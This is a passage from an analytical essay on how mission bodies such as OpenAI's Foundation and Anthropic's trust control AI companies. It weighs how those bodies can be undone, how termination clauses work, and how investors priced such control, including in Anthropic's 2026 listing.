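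The theory fits part of what has happened since it appeared in 2025. OpenAI removed its profit cap that October to attract investors. But OpenAI's plan when the chapter was written would also have ended the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general stopped that. Drift on that point was therefore not inevitable, although it took public regulators to prevent it. The theory is also difficult to disprove, because almost any commercial decision by an AI company can count as drift. A fairer test would compare how often mission bodies refuse something profitable, but too few refusals are publicly documented to do that.

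### Dependence on executives for information

A mission body can also serve executives without knowing it, if the executives control what information it receives. A body with a reserved veto but no board seats is the most exposed to this, because it may learn only about the decisions the company sends it for approval. A part-time committee without staff is nearly as exposed. Directors who hold a majority can order an inquiry and dismiss an executive who hides something, but OpenAI's directors had those powers in 2022 and still learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

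Distance from the company makes this worse. *Amoral Drift* suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit directors were so far removed from its daily work that they misjudged the staff in 2023. Separation protects trustees from management's influence, but it can also leave them unaware of what employees think.

Anthropic's trustees have some contact with the company's staff. Bernanke, for example, will advise on its economic research. That should help him understand the company, but he will learn mostly from colleagues he likes and wants to help. Trustees also need some information that doesn't pass through management, from their own analysts, outside assessors or employees who can approach them in confidence.

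### Who can undo each form?

People who can't influence a mission body may try to weaken or abolish it. The table compares how they could do this at the companies whose rules are known.

| Form and example | Who can undo it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Full appointment control: OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's own board, by giving up its special Class N stock | 21 days' notice to California's attorney general, who can object in court |
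| Phased majority: Anthropic's trust under the 2024 charter | Stockholders, by a vote of up to 85% or by separate votes of three groups | 75% of the board also had to agree to a charter change |
| The same trust after the listing | The founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading | Neither group can do it alone |
| Listed powers and vetoes: Ben & Jerry's independent board | The owner, by changing the bylaws | The 2000 merger agreement, if a court enforces it in time |
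| Mission committee: OpenAI's committee before October 2025 | OpenAI's board, by resolution | Nothing outside the board |
| The same committee since October 2025 | The Foundation's board can change some powers | Notice to the attorney general, and an agreement that protects the power to halt releases |

An unprotected committee is the weakest form because a board resolution, the easiest of these measures to pass, can remove it. The Foundation's control is the hardest for outsiders to remove because the decision belongs to the Foundation. This protects very well against investors, but it is less useful if the company has already won over the Foundation's directors, who would have to refuse to give up control.

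The attorney general is then the last defence, and a better one than Anthropic's trust has. *Amoral Drift* points out that Anthropic's stockholders might sue trustees who damage the company, but presumably would not sue trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable. An attorney general has no stake in the share price and could sue the OpenAI Foundation for that kind of neglect.

A private contract could also weaken a mission body without changing its formal powers. In October 2026 loops noticed that Anthropic's charter referred to a "Voting Agreement" that seemed to include the trust and might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. Before relying on a trust's right to appoint a majority, outsiders would need to know about any promises it has made about how to use that right.

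In a student note for a New York University law journal, Van den Hoek ranked protections for a company's mission. She found that formal control outlasted contractual promises at Ben & Jerry's, and that profit caps, general veto rights and mission statements in a company's articles had offered limited protection. OpenAI removed its profit cap a few months later, which fits her ranking.

Ben & Jerry's new owner later changed the bylaws and broke the independent directors' formal control, which complicates the ranking. Van den Hoek had also argued that the right to sell and vote a company's shares ultimately shapes its character, and that part of her analysis has held up better. Formal control lasts if the mission body holds it through its own share, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the charter stops others from changing that share's rights.

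### Can a mission body be too independent?

Most remedies for capture make a mission body harder to influence or remove. Fried and Reiter think this creates a different danger. They call the members of such bodies "agents without principals", because investors can't replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for serving a goal as open-ended as the good of humanity. The usual fear is that these members will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, harming both the investors and the mission.

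The sample is only three companies. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, investors had no way to remove the mission body, and each company had a public crisis that left the mission body further from its goal. Anthropic's investors originally had a termination clause, and the company has had no such crisis.

Two failures out of two cases are very little evidence about how often such bodies fail. If half of them failed, two picked at random would both be failures a quarter of the time. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement also worked tolerably for about two decades before it failed. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such bodies might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely.

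*Amoral Drift* has a small sample partly because it leaves out two kinds of company controlled by mission bodies. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have no outside investors, and the bodies that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk have goals closely aligned with investors' interests. These exclusions are sensible for a study of severe conflict, but they remove the long-lived examples. The paper also reports that research has found foundation-owned companies relatively successful at making a profit.

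The two crises don't clearly show that the directors had too much power. The directors of Ben & Jerry's ended up further from their goal because Unilever could sell the Israeli business without their consent. A stronger veto might have cost Unilever more, but it would have stopped the sale and served the mission as the directors saw it. OpenAI's directors had ample legal power but prepared badly. Directors answerable to investors would probably have avoided both crises, as Fried and Reiter argue, but they might also have approved whatever the company wanted to sell.

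Their argument is strongest as a warning that somebody outside the mission body needs a way to step in, because rules that protect conscientious trustees from removal also protect reckless and captured ones. At Anthropic, the founders and employees together appear to have that power, which helps against reckless trustees but gives the final say to people the trust is supposed to check. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's Foundation are better placed to act if it is captured, because they can go to court over neglect of the mission but can't dismiss directors merely for costing investors money.

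## Which forms will investors accept, and at what price?

When OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control in December 2024, it gave investors' wishes as a reason, writing that at the scale of funding it sought, they "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Investors who had supplied $6.6 billion that October had reportedly already gained the right to ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

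SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, set a more expensive condition. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, valuing the company at $300 billion. If OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, the total could fall to $20 billion. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss's warning that venture investors can use staged payments to press AI start-ups to give safety less priority.

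After talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI gave up the plan in May 2025 and kept the nonprofit in control. SoftBank stayed in anyway and finished paying for its investment that December.

Investors did gain something valuable when OpenAI removed its profit cap. Under the 2019 rules, OpenAI's first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Ordinary shares have no such cap and are much easier to list on a stock exchange. But as Fried and Reiter point out, removing the cap did not reduce the powers of the nonprofit's directors or make them answerable to investors. OpenAI's investors got conventional equity but had to accept most of the company's custom control arrangements.

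This suggests that the investors cared more about their share of the profits than about who appointed the board. They had little choice, though, because the attorneys general would not let the nonprofit give up control, and the alternative was to walk away from a company whose value was rising quickly. In October 2025, employees sold shares at a $500 billion valuation, two-thirds higher than the one at which SoftBank invested in March, although by then it was widely known that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

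OpenAI has since found it harder to raise money. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year, citing safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September but lowered both figures because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

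OpenAI's losses would put off investors no matter who appointed its directors. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Anthropic, whose mission body has less power, had just sold shares at a higher valuation, but the gap in losses makes it hard to attribute OpenAI's trouble raising money to the Foundation's control.

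### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is the main market test so far, because it let the public buy shares in an AI developer whose board a mission body can control. The company priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78 (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). That price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*), more than 50% above the $965 billion valuation from its private funding round in May, but below the $2 trillion reported before the listing.

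The public offering raised $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Zinner reports that the shares slipped back to around $83 on the second day of trading before closing at $88.91, which is 7% above the offer price.

Anthropic gave buyers plenty of warning about its governance. On the cover of its October filing, it called its structure "novel" and pointed readers to a separate group of risk factors on the subject. It also warned that public stockholders' votes would rarely matter.

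Some analysts had expected this to hurt the price. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a PBC. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies for investors, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and thought the prospectus could lower the score to 5.5 or raise it to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Its open questions included whether the founders would take control and what would happen to the trust.

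Governance specialists were curious about the structure but reluctant to predict how it would perform. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker it was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen." ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thought the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

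In the same article, the law professor Stavros Gadinis described one way PBC status could cost stockholders money. If a bidder offers far more than an ordinary company is worth, its directors may have a duty to sell, even if they think the buyer will harm the public. He gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. A PBC's directors can weigh that harm and refuse the offer, and the stockholders then miss out on the higher price.

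The strong sale may also reflect how Anthropic presented itself. Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors who believed this may have paid $83 because they expected the trust to cost them almost nothing. The high price would then be a bad sign for anyone relying on the trust, even though it helped Anthropic's finances.

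### Separating the trust from growth and founder control

The discount for the trust is the difference between the $83 offer price and what investors would have paid for the same company without the trust. No one can observe that second price, so the discount could be large, small or zero. The figures in this table are invented, and all three rows produce the real offer price.

| Price with neither the trust nor founder control | Effect of the trust | Effect of founder control | Offer price |
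|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | None | None | $83 |
| $95 | –$10 | –$2 | $83 |
| $85 | –$7 | +$5 | $83 |

Growth makes the first column very hard to estimate. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz describes that as a disappointing quarter. Even small differences in how long investors expect such growth to last lead to very different valuations of the company. The offer price was 12% above the middle of the target range, so a 5% discount for the trust would be smaller than that change, even though it would amount to nearly $80 billion.

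Founder control could have raised or lowered the price. Some investors dislike shares whose votes can't change anything. But Lichtenberg reports research by the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control improves returns, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on it. Founder control could still have made buyers more comfortable with Anthropic. They could also have been reassured by the belief that the founders, with the employees' support, would overrule the trust if it did something ruinous.

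In the private sale, the seven companies paid the same $83 as the public for Class N stock, which differs from the public's shares mainly in having no general vote. They apparently placed no value on the vote, which makes sense when the founders can already outvote everyone else. But the trust elects the same four directors whichever class an investor holds, so comparing the two classes can't isolate the trust's effect on price.

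These buyers were also unusual because five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and so benefit when it has more money to spend. Zinner adds that Google's purchase of about $10 billion and AMD's of $2.5 billion counted towards financing they had already agreed to provide. Nearly half of the $26 billion therefore came from existing commitments that were paid early.

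Better evidence may come from daily trading. If the trust's directors block a major release and Anthropic's shares fall much further than its competitors', the difference will give a rough idea of what investors think the decision cost them.

Investors will also get more chances to ask for changes. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, but Zinner puts its long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion. Revenue may cover much of this. If it doesn't, the company will have to raise more money from investors, who may be less eager than they were in November.

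### Does a termination clause make a mission majority tolerable?

Fried and Reiter argue that a stockholder termination clause makes a company with a mission majority much safer to invest in. Directors who know that stockholders can remove both them and the trustees behind them will avoid pursuing the mission in ways that nearly all stockholders oppose, and if they don't, the stockholders can remove them. OpenAI's investors had no such clause in 2023 and nearly lost everything.

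Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use the clause against directors who are preventing a real disaster. Most stockholders would not want the disaster either, and those who wanted to go ahead might fear public anger or government action. On this view, the clause mainly restrains mission directors who behave unreasonably.

This argument works best when the danger is obvious. Suppose Fernhill AI, the invented company, is worth $100 billion and has a model that would add $20 billion to its value. The trust's directors block the release because they see a 1% chance that the model will cause $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the public is better off without the release. But in a disaster the stockholders would lose only their company, then worth $120 billion. A 1% chance of that costs them $1.2 billion on average, far less than the $20 billion gain. They could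 also sincerely believe that the trust's estimate is too high.

If the model were worth only $100 million, few stockholders would bother to organise a vote. The clause therefore weakens a mission body most when caution is expensive, which is when the body most needs to resist pressure. The clause can weaken the body even if nobody calls a vote, because directors who expect to lose one may approve the release themselves. Investors who own shares across the whole economy would bear some of the damage and might vote for caution, but $5 trillion of harm would fall mostly on people who own no Fernhill stock.

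Fried and Reiter concede that a termination clause makes a mission body more likely to do too little and would "substantially degrade" its ability to protect society. They still favour the clause because they worry more about a body that nobody can remove, and they doubt that many companies will choose to create one.

But the clause seems less necessary as a concession to investors than their argument implies. They wrote in May 2026, when Anthropic's investors could still hope to use it. Six months later the public bought $93.5 billion of stock, even though public shareholders could not end the trust on their own. OpenAI's investors have no termination clause either, and they have kept investing, though lately less than the company wanted.

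A fast-growing market leader can probably get investors to accept terms they would refuse from anyone else. A weaker company might need the clause to raise money at all. Anthropic's public investors may also have taken some comfort in knowing that the founders and staff own a lot of stock and would lose heavily if the trust wrecked the business.

### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

Investors have traded shares in foundation-controlled companies for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk with about three-quarters of the votes and a little over a quarter of the shares. In 2025 it used that power in a dispute over the board, because it wanted a faster and wider change of directors than the company's chair, Helge Lund, would accept. The company's share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024, as its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it in weight-loss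 drugs.

On October 21, Lund and the six other independent directors announced they would leave. At a stockholders' meeting on November 14, the foundation used its votes to elect its candidates. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became chair of the company. Some outside investors objected to one person holding both posts but lacked the votes to prevent it.

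This was a drastic use of appointment power, aimed at commercial recovery. Fried and Reiter explain that such an aim is normal at Novo Nordisk because of the foundation's four objectives. One is to give the company a stable basis. The other three are to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which need money from the company for many years to come. Outside investors therefore want much the same result as the foundation, even if they may dislike its judgement.

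The Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate company, exists to fund a school for children from poor families. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees were considering selling the company because too much of the school's wealth depended on one stock, and Hershey's share price jumped by about 25%. The chewing-gum company Wrigley eventually offered $12.5 billion. Employees, former pupils and residents of the town of Hershey campaigned against a sale, and Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order that delayed it. In September the trustees voted 10–7 to abandon the sale.

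The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that this decision cost stockholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million that belonged to the trust. The jump of July 2002 is perhaps the closest thing to a market price for a mission body's control, since it shows how much more investors would pay once they thought the control might end. But it overstates the cost, because shares in almost any company rise when a takeover looks likely. Hershey's investors mainly lost the chance of a high bid, the same loss that Gadinis describes for PBCs. At Anthropic the founders can also block a merger, so its public investors would have little hope of a takeover even without the trust.

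Both companies show that investors will buy shares that leave a foundation in charge, but they are much weaker evidence that investors will accept a mission body whose purpose may require it to give up profit. Fried and Reiter stress that Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and that the company's directors, who run an ordinary corporation, must put stockholders first. The OpenAI Foundation's mission does not require its directors to protect investors' returns, so an investor who is comfortable with the Hershey Trust's control could still have reason to refuse to invest in OpenAI.

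A mission body's formal purpose is an imperfect guide to what it will cost investors. The trustees abandoned the sale in 2002 because of pressure from a town and the state attorney general, giving up a very large sum even though their mission needed the money. The attorney general prevented a charity from selling its control of a company, much as his counterparts in California and Delaware did in OpenAI's case 23 years later.

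### What two newer laboratories chose

Two people at the centre of OpenAI's 2023 crisis have since founded AI companies, and neither company is publicly known to have a mission body. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a promise to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, before it had a product. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, a PBC, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. According to press reports, Murati's board vote outweighs those of all the other directors combined.

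If those reports are right, Thinking Machines' investors accepted a board they can't control. They may not mind being outvoted as long as the person outvoting them owns a large part of the company and wants it to succeed. A trustee with no shares doesn't give them that reassurance, and Anthropic looks for trustees who are independent in this way.

The two companies fit Fried and Reiter's prediction that few others will copy OpenAI, but we can't infer from them what investors would have refused, because the founders may never have proposed a trust. After their experience in 2023, Sutskever and Murati each had personal reasons to avoid a similar structure, whatever their investors thought of it.

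### Would investors prefer a narrow veto?

There are good reasons to think so. Venture capital investors know how to negotiate vetoes, and a short list limits what can go wrong.

Suppose investors in Fernhill, worth $100 billion, expect a 10% chance each year that the trust will delay a major release, and that a delay would cost them $2 billion. A release veto costs them $200 million a year on average. A trust with a board majority could cause the same delay and could also dismiss the chief executive. If investors see a 2% chance each year of a dismissal that halves the company's value, the majority costs them another $1 billion a year on average. They would want a much lower share price to accept a board majority.

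The result depends mainly on the second figure, which is a guess more about people than about law. Investors who think the trustees and managers get on well might put the chance of such a dismissal close to zero, in which case the two forms would cost them about the same.

A veto also has drawbacks for investors that a majority does not. Directors owe legal duties to the company and its stockholders, and they have to manage the budget as well as the risks. A trust that holds only a veto may owe stockholders very little, and it doesn't have to find the money to replace a product it has blocked. It could also withhold consent to a release to win a concession on something outside the list of decisions it can veto.

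There is little evidence of what investors prefer. Since no AI developer is known to have adopted this form, there is no price to examine. OpenAI's investors accepted a committee that can halt releases, but they accepted it together with full appointment control, so nobody can tell which of the two bothered them more.

The nearest example from another industry is U.S. Steel. Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to pay $55 a share, and it paid that price in June 2025 even though the American government now held a golden share with veto rights. The vetoes didn't lower the price, but Nippon Steel had spent 18 months fighting for permission to buy the company, and it got permission by accepting the golden share. Unilever's losses over Ben & Jerry's show that even a short list of vetoes can be expensive.

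A start-up could settle the question more directly than any of these cases by asking the same investors, before its next funding round, to quote two prices for its shares, one with a safety veto and one with a majority that phases in. The difference would be the first real measurement of what investors charge for a mission body's control.
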